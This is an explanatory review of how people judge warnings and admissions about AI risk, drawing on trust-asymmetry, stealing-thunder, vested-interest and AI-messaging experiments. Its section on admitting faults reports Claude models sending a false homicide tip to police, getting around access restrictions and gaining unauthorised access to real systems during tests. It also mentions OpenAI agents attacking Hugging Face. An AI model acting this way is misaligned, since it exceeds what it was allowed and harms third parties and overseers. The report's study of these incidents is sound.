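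The effect predicts different reactions to different speakers. An independent critic who says that an AI system is dangerous is giving bad news, which people believe more easily than good news, and has no product to protect. Listeners should accept this claim most readily, unless they suspect the critic of another motive.

People tend to find bad news more credible than good news, so they should believe a company's warning about its own product more than they would believe its reassurance. But the warning is also bad news about the company, so trust asymmetry predicts that people will believe more in the risk and trust the company less, which is roughly the position Greer took on Amodei's essay.

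It is particularly hard for a company to gain trust by saying its own product is safe. People believe good news less readily than bad news, and this claim also serves the company's interests. Even those who accept it will probably not trust the company much more, since they expect products to be safe anyway.

Many proposals for AI safety rely on independent evaluators to tell the public whether a company's systems are safe. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that the preference for bad news didn't depend on the source's credibility, so even if evaluators' independence earns them trust, they may have more trouble convincing people that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. We can't tell from these results whether people would believe an evaluator's reassurance more than a company's warning, because that depends on whether the source or the direction of the news matters more.

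These findings may not all apply to warnings of an AI catastrophe. The participants were judging research on health hazards, whereas the claim that AI could kill everyone is a forecast for which no equivalent test exists. People may also examine unwelcome news more closely. Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a supposed test for an enzyme deficiency. Those who got the bad result took longer to accept that the test had finished and rated it as less accurate. A frightening claim about AI may likewise get more attention but also closer scrutiny, which would hurt anyone whose warning rests on weak evidence. People who are believed at first can also lose credibility later if the harm they warned of doesn't arrive.

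### How many successes make up for a failure?

A simple calculation shows how demanding trust asymmetry can be. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that each success adds 1 point of trust and each failure removes 5. If a proportion *p* of an organisation's actions succeed, the average change in trust per action is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 5 = 6*p* − 5.

The organisation gains trust on average only if its probability of success, *p*, is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. If it succeeds in nine of ten actions, it gains 4 points overall. If it succeeds in eight, it loses 2 points, even though it succeeds four times as often as it fails.

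The calculation assumes that the public hears about everything, but Slovic's point about visibility suggests it doesn't. If people hear about every failure but only one success in ten, a success adds only 0.1 points on average. The organisation then needs 50 successes to offset each failure, so its break-even success rate is 5/5.1, or about 98%. Publicising successes would help, but a company that announces every uneventful day will soon bore people or make them suspect it is hiding something.

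A ratio like five to one can follow from sensible reasoning, though it may look unfair. If an honest company covers up a problem in one month out of 100, and a dishonest company in one month out of five (these numbers are invented too), someone who learns of a cover-up should multiply the odds that the company is dishonest by 20. An honest company has no cover-up in 99% of months and a dishonest one in 80%, so a clean month should improve the odds of honesty by a factor of only about 1.24. It takes about 14 clean months to cancel out one cover-up. Clean months count for even less if most cover-ups are never discovered.

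On this reasoning, how much a failure should reduce trust depends on what it reveals. A lie is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people seldom lie. Careful companies also have accidents, so an accident need not do much damage to trust in a company's integrity if the company deals with it openly. Slovic's students couldn't agree on whether a serious accident that the staff brought under control was good or bad news.

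### Admitting a fault first

AI companies increasingly have to decide how to publish bad news about their own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites and servers, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around an access restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic wrote that it was important to be transparent about such behaviour, and that the cases had caused "minimal real-world impact".

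During an automated test on 18 July, a Claude model sent false information about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

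Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police. Most of the 81-day delay therefore reflects on the company's competence, because it wasn't monitoring its tests closely enough. Only the last nine days could reflect on its integrity, and a company may need some of that time to check the facts. A reader who knows only that Anthropic took months to report the false tip could easily conclude that it kept quiet on purpose.

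Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before others do. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this on mock jurors and found that damaging facts hurt a side less when its own lawyer raised them first. *Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) reported a similar result for organisations. People found an organisation more credible when it was the first to report its own crisis, and those who found it more credible thought the crisis less severe.

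The benefit of admitting a fault before somebody else exposes it is not guaranteed. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that it disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using a tactic on them. Critics of AI companies often make a similar accusation, that frank talk about danger is really marketing. These experiments also compare admitting a fault with having somebody else expose it. They show that admitting it can be better, but not that it raises trust above where it would have been if nobody had found out.

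Anthropic was only partly the first to disclose its own bad news. It told the police before anyone else could, but the police also spoke publicly on the day of the report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) carried their account and described the report as something Anthropic planned to publish. Anthropic had also decided not to name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those were good reasons, but the decision meant that many readers learned about this case from the people it had affected, who were angry.

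That may have influenced how dangerous the incident seemed. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports experiments in which people read invented news stories about an agency that either responded to citizens' concerns about a risk or did not. In two of the experiments, readers perceived more risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, although the information about the risk was the same. This result concerns perceived risk, not trust in the agency. Still, if people react to AI incidents in the same way, an argument over late reporting could make an incident look more dangerous than the facts alone would. The Philadelphia police agreed that the damage was limited, but said this did not "diminish the seriousness" of what had happened.

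Reporting faster also makes it easier to miss things. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, following a similar disclosure by OpenAI (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). On 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 test transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

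A company that waits until it has checked everything looks secretive, but if it publishes early, it may have to announce more bad news later. It can make those later announcements less damaging by saying at the start that its search is incomplete. The huge number of transcripts without a serious incident probably won't help much. Most of them showed no sign that the model had internet access, so they are weak evidence of how often it misbehaves when it has the chance. An uneventful transcript also does little to build trust outside the company, just as a day of safe operation does little for trust in Slovic's plant.

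A company that cared only about its reputation might not disclose such things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting a fault lowers trust by 5 points and getting caught hiding it lowers trust by 15. Admitting it is then better for the company only if the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. For the false tip, which sat unread among the spam, the chance was presumably much lower. Outside evaluators with access to a company's records would raise that chance, and a law that required companies to report incidents could add a penalty for hiding them.

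## When do people suspect the motives behind a warning?

A company that admits a fault gets credit for honesty only if people can't think of a selfish reason for the admission. The same applies to warnings about AI. Few people can check whether AI agents could take over the internet, but anyone can ask why the head of an AI company would say so. They may conclude that he has a vested interest, meaning a stake that gives him a reason to say it whether or not it is true.

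### How listeners discount a speaker

Psychologists worked out much of how this happens in the 1970s. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment she had carried out with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken:

1. Participants read about a small town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could make major changes to its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers balanced the description so that participants started out neutral.
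2. Participants then learned about a lawyer who was running for mayor. Some found out whether he had earlier ties to industry or to environmental interests. Some found out who was in his audience: either company workers, or environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.
3. They received part of his campaign speech, which always took the environmental side.
4. They judged why he had taken that position and how far they agreed with it.

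The speech had less effect when participants could explain it by the lawyer's background or audience rather than by the river itself. If he had an environmental background, they suspected what the researchers called a knowledge bias, meaning that his past had given him a one-sided picture of the facts. They thought he was sincere but less likely to be right. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they suspected a reporting bias, meaning that he was telling his audience what it wanted to hear, and they thought he was insincere as well. He was more persuasive when he took the environmental side despite having ties to industry or speaking to the company's workers.

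Wood explains this with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. When listeners see another possible reason for a statement, such as the speaker's career, they attribute it less to the facts (discounting). When the speaker had a reason to say the opposite, listeners conclude that the facts must be compelling (augmentation).

She also lists nine earlier studies in which people who spoke against their apparent loyalties or interests generally seemed more honest and expert, and changed more minds. In the best known, by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. The effect didn't always appear, and few researchers had checked what listeners expected the speaker to say. Research on "reluctant testimony" also suggests that speakers who testify against their own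 side are more persuasive than biased speakers, but no more persuasive than neutral ones. On that evidence, an executive's warning about his own product might at best be as persuasive as the same warning from a disinterested scientist.

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the speaker could gain by giving it. To use invented numbers, suppose an executive would call her product dangerous 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe. Her warning should then multiply a listener's odds that the product is dangerous by 12. Now suppose that warnings attract investors, so she would issue one 40% of the time even if the product were safe. Her warning should then multiply the odds by only 1.5. A listener who suspects this motive has good reason to treat the warning as weak evidence of danger, but not as evidence that the product is safe.

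People don't apply this scrutiny evenly. In experiments that PsyPost describes, participants who noticed a salesperson's ulterior motive still trusted the pitch more if they already liked that brand of laptop. Someone who already worries about AI may likewise forgive an executive's stake, while an enthusiast may use it to dismiss the warning. Accusations of bad motives can also do damage even when they are unfair. PsyPost (2018) reported two studies in which attacking scientists' motives worked as well as attacking their science, although Barnes, one of the researchers, warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single publication.

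Suspicion can also be useful, because a listener who distrusts the speaker has a reason to look at the evidence. In the experiment in *Beware of vested interests*, people read a claim for or against banning an unhealthy product, next to a table of figures that contradicted it. The claim came from a university scientist, an industry lobbyist or a speaker for public health insurance. According to the paper's subtitle, vigilance improved reasoning about the evidence "for some people".

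### The carbon-capture experiments

An AI company that says it puts safety first is in much the same position as an oil company that says it wants to protect the climate. Dutch psychologists studied such oil companies when the Netherlands was considering carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and stores it underground.

In the first of three studies in *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009), 264 Dutch people answered online questions about a real organisation they had heard of, either an environmental group or an industrial company. They trusted the environmental groups more, rating them 5.02 out of 7 against 4.27 for the companies, though they thought both equally competent. They also thought the groups were acting for the public and the companies for themselves. Once Terwel took these perceived motives into account, the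 remaining difference in trust was no longer statistically significant. That fits the idea that perceived motives explain the gap, but a survey can't prove it.

The other two studies were experiments. In one, 78 students read part of a report in favour of carbon capture, believing it came from either environmental groups or industry. The report gave either an environmental reason (less acidification) or an economic one (more Dutch exports). A pilot group had found the two reasons equally credible. Trust averaged 4.12 when the reason matched the motive students expected and 3.55 when it didn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This applied to both kinds of organisation, so an environmental group could also lose trust by talking about exports.

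In the last study, 51 students read only industry's reasons. Trust averaged 3.84 when the companies gave two economic reasons, 2.84 when they gave two environmental ones and 4.10 when they gave one of each. Ratings of honesty followed roughly the same pattern and explained at least part of the difference in trust. Students seem to have thought that companies giving only environmental reasons were hiding their real ones. However, Terwel did not include a group that read no reasons, so we can't tell whether admitting an economic motive raised trust or claiming an environmental one lowered it.

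Terwel applies this to the Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage structure that Shell planned to sink at sea in 1995. Shell said the environmental risk was negligible, and Greenpeace portrayed sinking as the cheap option. Terwel thinks the public would have been more willing to accept the plan if Shell had acknowledged its economic interest.

Terwel also worked on three follow-up experiments, which appear in de Vries's *Pitfalls in the communication about CO2 capture and storage* (2014) and in a 2015 journal article. Participants read that a fictitious company, Baptiste Oil and Gas, was investing in carbon capture. The company said it was doing so either for the environment or for profit. The researchers then measured how much participants suspected greenwashing, the practice of making a company look greener than it is. De Vries gives BP as a real example. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum"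 in 2000 and was publicly accused of greenwashing in 2008 because it was still investing mainly in fossil fuels.

All three experiments found more suspicion when the company gave an environmental reason. But when Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway with a much larger sample, the effect vanished:

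| Experiment | Participants analysed | Suspicion of greenwashing, environmental reason | Suspicion of greenwashing, profit reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, first | 57, including a group given no reason | 5.50 | 3.56 |
| De Vries, second | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 |
| De Vries, third | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 |
| Løhre and colleagues' repeat of the second | about 175 | 4.30 | 4.41 |

Almost half of the Norwegian participants (including some who read about a construction company instead) couldn't correctly say which reason the company had given, but excluding them made little difference to the results. Løhre and colleagues point out that carbon capture was controversial in the Netherlands in 2010, when the original experiment took place, because of a planned storage site at Barendrecht. That may have made Dutch students more suspicious. The original result may also have been a false positive, which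 is more likely with such small groups.

The Norwegians also had a slightly better opinion of companies that gave an environmental reason, or both reasons, than of companies that mentioned only profit. The advice to admit commercial motives rests on studies of small groups, mostly of Dutch students, and the largest test doesn't support it. Giving both reasons looks safest, because it produced the highest average trust in Terwel's last study and did about as well in Norway as the environmental reason alone. For an AI company, this would mean saying that it builds powerful models to make money and keep up with competitors, and that it also worries about what they might do. The phrase "prudence over profit" in Amodei's essay is closer to giving only the public-spirited reason.

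### Is a doom warning a sales pitch?

An AI executive who says his technology could kill people seems to be doing the opposite of the carbon-capture companies, which claimed credit for a good deed. Critics reply that his warning still serves his interests.

Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture at Boston College, makes the commercial version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Coxon had written in his resignation thread that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a danger can be real and still work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings at enormous valuations, and investors will only pay such prices for an extraordinarily powerful technology. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He thinks the warnings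 help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, so he doesn't need to accuse anybody of lying.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. He says journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. In the terms of Wood's experiment, Ball suspects a knowledge bias, while Greer, who thinks AI executives are serving themselves, suspects a reporting bias. Proof that an executive is sincere would answer Greer's suspicion but not Ball's.

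Critics also suspect that the companies want rules that protect them from competition. Greer's group, Fight for the Future, warned lawmakers against "entrenching the largest players" or undermining open source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The concern makes economic sense, because if a law required safety tests that cost $20 million per model (an invented figure), a company with billions in revenue could easily afford them, while a start-up might have to close. Amodei asked governments to make other companies adopt a safeguard that Anthropic was adopting voluntarily. His request fits this suspicion, but it could also be innocent, since a company that pays for a safeguard alone gives an advantage to rivals who skip it.

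There is also a strong case that AI companies' warnings are not advertising. Companies with dangerous products usually play down the danger, because talking about it invites regulation and frightens customers. The fear of AI is also older than the products it supposedly advertises. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. And people with no AI model to sell, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, issue starker warnings than the executives do.

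The sales-pitch theory explains some statements better than others. The prospect of extinction makes a model sound powerful, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police makes it sound unreliable. It is also unclear how a company would sell more by asking for limits on its own rate of progress, unless the limits hurt its rivals more. Serazio offers no evidence that warnings have increased sales or investment. He studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the themes he mentions include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies rely on more ordinary appeals when they pay for advertising.

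Some companies say their work could kill everyone, yet continue it. They usually explain that a competitor would build the technology anyway, which may be true but also serves their interests. Listeners can reasonably give an executive's warning less weight for this reason, but the conflict of interest doesn't show that the danger is invented, since people with a financial interest in a claim are sometimes right.

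### Does talking about safety remind people of danger?

Serazio thinks warnings help sell AI. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, also published in Fortune, Gioino (2026) argues that they put people off. By presenting Anthropic as the safe company, she writes, Amodei implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe and keeps people thinking about the danger.

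She draws a comparison with airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s unwritten rules kept mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of airline advertisements because they might make people think of a crash. In the 1980s, amid hijackings and bomb threats, Pan Am ran a campaign to reassure passengers about its security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

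The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Popp's research shows what airlines believed about their customers, not whether an advertisement with a mountain in it sold fewer tickets. Lockerbie shows how bad a reassurance can look after a disaster, but the bombing would have damaged Pan Am whatever its advertisements had said. Sandman found that the same risk seemed greater when news stories described an angry public meeting, which offers some indirect support. But those stories were about conflict, and an advertisement that calmly mentions safety may not have the same effect.

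Gioino reports that in August 2026 Amodei blamed the public's negative view of AI on the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases, and not on what he or other executives had said about risk. Opinion polls can't show which explanation is right, because people heard warnings and used AI products over the same period. An experiment could get closer by showing random groups the same AI product with a safety claim, a warning or neither, then asking how dangerous and capable it seemed and whether they would buy it. It would also test Serazio's theory.

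Each theory could be right about a different audience. Amodei has said that an emphasis on safety reassures corporate customers, who have to worry about what a model might do to their business. Investors may take the same message as a sign of power, and the general public may hear only that AI is dangerous.

Even if safety talk does put customers off, that isn't a good reason for AI companies to keep quiet. Airlines could leave safety out of their advertisements partly because the law still made them explain it on board. The public has fewer other ways to learn what AI companies disclose about their own systems. Silence would also make it harder for people to judge which companies deserve trust.

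*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites the researcher Lynn Frewer, who links distrust to the perception that someone is giving accurate information only to protect themselves. ChatGPT's reminder to check important information is true and useful, but users could easily think it is there only to protect the company.

### What other warners stand to gain and lose

Executives aren't the only people with something at stake:

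| Who warns | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI executive | Investors' interest, or rules that hurt rivals more | Customers, and freedom from regulation |
| Employee who resigns | Public attention and a new career | Salary, unvested shares and future jobs in the industry |
| Academic | Influence and research funding | Standing among colleagues if the warning looks foolish |
| Charity with wealthy donors | Donations and political influence | Its reason to exist if the danger turns out to be small |

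Employees who resign have the best claim to be speaking against their interests, since they give up an income. Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, which would probably lose value if governments slowed AI down as he wanted, and this makes him more believable. But if Serazio is right that fear sells AI, his warning might raise the value of that equity. Whether a warning seems to go against the speaker's interests therefore depends on whether the listener already believes that such warnings slow AI down or help sell it.

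A speaker's sacrifice also does not remove a suspicion of knowledge bias. Ball describes Coxon as a junior researcher and complains that journalists hardly questioned where his claims came from. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon had left the company and Hubinger spoke as an employee, so their financial positions differ. But both had worked among people with similar fears, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

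Academics usually depend less on AI companies, but some have worked for them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and he has since won a Nobel Prize, so he has little need to advance his career. His decades developing the technology make him one of the people best placed to judge it, though someone could argue that scientists tend to overestimate the power of what they have spent decades developing. Listeners therefore need to know the reasons for his warning as well as his background.

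Charities probably start with an advantage if people assume their motives are public-spirited, as respondents to Terwel's survey did with environmental groups. A donor with a commercial interest could undo that advantage. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and in March 2023 he signed its letter calling for a pause. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI. A suspicious reader could easily attribute the letter to Musk's commercial interest, whether or not AI is dangerous. These facts don't show that the institute wrote the letter to help him, and many of the other signatories had no such stake.

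### Which acts could answer suspicion?

Anyone can claim to be sincere, so the claim proves little. An act is better evidence if an insincere person would lose too much by copying it. But some sacrifices are weaker evidence than they look. Giving up shares worth $1 million would not make sense for an insincere employee who valued the publicity at less than that, but it could for one who expected to earn more from a bestselling book.

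Admitting outside evaluators should be stronger evidence, because a company that has exaggerated its precautions risks exposure, while an honest one loses only some time and privacy. Evaluators can also correct a knowledge bias, since they examine the systems and not just the sincerity of the people who describe them. Both benefits depend on evaluators being free to look where they like and publish what they find. If the company controls what they see, a dishonest company can invite them in without risking exposure.

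Once a law requires a precaution, a company that takes it reveals little about its motives, because the law is enough to explain the decision. But the public then has less need to know the motives, if the regulator enforces the law. A company does reveal something about its motives when it supports a proposed rule, unless the rule would hurt its competitors more. To weaken the suspicion that they want to hurt competitors, executives could back rules that exempt small developers and put most of the cost on companies like their own.

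The experiments only partly support this. Terwel thought that concrete action might build more trust than words, but feared that people would see it as image-building, and left the question to future research. The Norwegian results suggest he was right to worry. Every participant read that the company was investing in a cleaner technology, yet on average they rated their suspicion that it was acting strategically, for example for publicity, at 5.16 out of 7. The reason the company gave for investing made little difference. Spending money on a good cause doesn't seem to be enough to prevent suspicion, since a company can also advertise that spending.

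Acts that give outsiders power over a company look more promising, because a citizens' board impressed Slovic's students and British respondents valued liability rules for GM crops. But both groups were rating measures in a questionnaire, not reacting to a company that had accepted them. None of these studies tested whether people believe a speaker more after he gives up money to speak. The study of the criminal who argued for stronger prosecutors comes closest, but he only said something unexpected.

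## What have experiments with AI risk messages found?

The experiments on suspicion covered river pollution, carbon capture and courtroom testimony. Since 2024, researchers have also tested messages about AI, usually to see whether a warning makes people worry more, want more regulation or take action.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this "distraction hypothesis" between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

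The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read a set of five headlines with short opening texts. One set presented AI as an existential risk, another described its immediate harms, and the third praised its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. Not every experiment used all three questions.

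The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction. Participants who read them rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less (by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale). That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

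This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make individuals forget about present harms. But people who rate dangers one at a time can rate them all highly, while legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, makes this distinction. It argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show whether extinction talk affects what institutions fund, whose expertise they use or what regulators look at.

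Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including belief in conspiracies and in falsehoods unrelated to AI. They did not measure trust in the people giving the warnings, so the experiments could not have detected a loss of that trust.

### Why jobs and children came first

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose case for creating "policy demand" appeared earlier, made people choose between dangers. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used a polling method called best-worst choice, or maximum difference scaling:

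1. The respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picks the most and the least compelling of the four as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.
3. The respondent does this 15 times with different sets.
4. The researchers turn the choices into a score for each message and average the scores by theme.

The simplest score for a message is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people saw a message and 350 picked it as best and 150 as worst, it would score 20%. This method prevents people from calling everything important, as they tend to do on ordinary rating scales. It also collects a lot of data from a modest sample, because each respondent sees each message about three times.

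Of the six message themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think the jobs theme did well because rising living costs made unemployment feel close. Children's safety matters to supporters of both American parties, and people in focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. There are no such cases for extinction. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. The focus groups also give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme, because participants cared about them but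 rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to themselves to retrain.

A ranking of messages doesn't show whether any of them persuades people. If a message about jobs led 12% of readers to write to their representative and one about extinction led 10% to do so, both would be very effective, but extinction would rank last. If the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%, the ranking would be the same, but neither message would have much effect. Researchers would need a comparison group that read no message to tell these cases apart.

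A last-place ranking also doesn't show that a message reduces trust in the speaker. Someone might rank extinction last because they think the claim is false, because they think it is true but hopeless, or because they have children and are worried about their job. Only the first reason involves doubt about the speaker's credibility.

Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could noticeably change its average. One mental health message, a first-person story about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality, scored badly enough to lower the average for the whole theme. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored differently.

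The researchers are campaigners who write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. This makes their result somewhat more believable, since they had no obvious wish to find that the argument that persuaded them didn't move most people. But Seismic's own polling in June 2025 had already pointed to jobs and relationships, so the test confirmed a strategy the group favoured. The test doesn't settle whether campaigners should choose themes by their popularity.

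A British trial had a similar result. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in March 2026 that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. The post compares this with a London protest held the month before by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. The protest was the group's biggest ever, and about 300 people came.

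Raising extinction may still work later in an argument. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a narrative that worked with all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. Focus groups can't show that this order causes people to accept the last step, but a test of isolated messages could not have detected such an effect at all.

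### Do people turn away from talk of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the public's cool response to extinction warnings partly with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and that they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message.

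In a typical experiment on terror management theory, psychologists ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something like watching television. Both groups then judge a person who praises their country and a person who criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will more strongly prefer the person who praises it. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) combined 277 experiments and found a moderate average effect. But experiments that find an effect are more likely to get published, which inflates averages of this kind.

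In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated one of the classic experiments in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 participants. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others worked without it, but neither group found the effect. Supporters of the theory dispute the analysis, and one failed replication doesn't refute hundreds of experiments. Still, a well-known result that can't be reproduced on this scale is a weak basis for advice to campaigners.

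The theory may also not apply to warnings about AI. These experiments remind people of death and then measure how they defend unrelated beliefs, such as patriotism, rather than whether they reject a warning about the thing that might kill them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI and are inferring from other fields.

They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they credit with changing public opinion and policy. The film is an awkward case because it should have failed if reminders of death put people off. They answer that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War and could relate nuclear war to their own experience. This may be true, but it suggests that familiarity matters more than the urge to avoid thoughts of death.

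Extinction may have ranked poorly because people don't expect it to happen, which is a simpler explanation than a fear of thinking about death. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought it less likely than AI's immediate harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people doubt it partly because they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development may therefore feel unrealistic.

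### What happens when people hear the whole argument?

A headline gives people little reason to change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken before and after an event of about an hour on the case for extinction risk, held at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

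The attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people had to choose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps.

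The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect of people hearing the argument properly for the first time. The drop among experts comes from only two people. Before the talk, attendees who knew the argument well were no more worried than those who knew little about it, which does not support the deficit model. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so their responses may not be typical of other people.

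That choice is the study's main weakness. The attendees' median estimate was already 50% before the talk, compared with 5% for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people took the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the remaining answers exaggerate the event's effect. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The survey shows that a willing audience can be more worried after hearing an argument about extinction, but it did not measure whether their trust in him changed.

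Small studies of AI risk messages are very sensitive to how researchers ask the question. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports that 79% of 100 Americans became more concerned after a short reading about AI risk. But Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, and offered three answers for "more concerned" and one for "less". Someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer its sender hopes for. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, and no comparison group read about something else. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, presents the study as a pilot.

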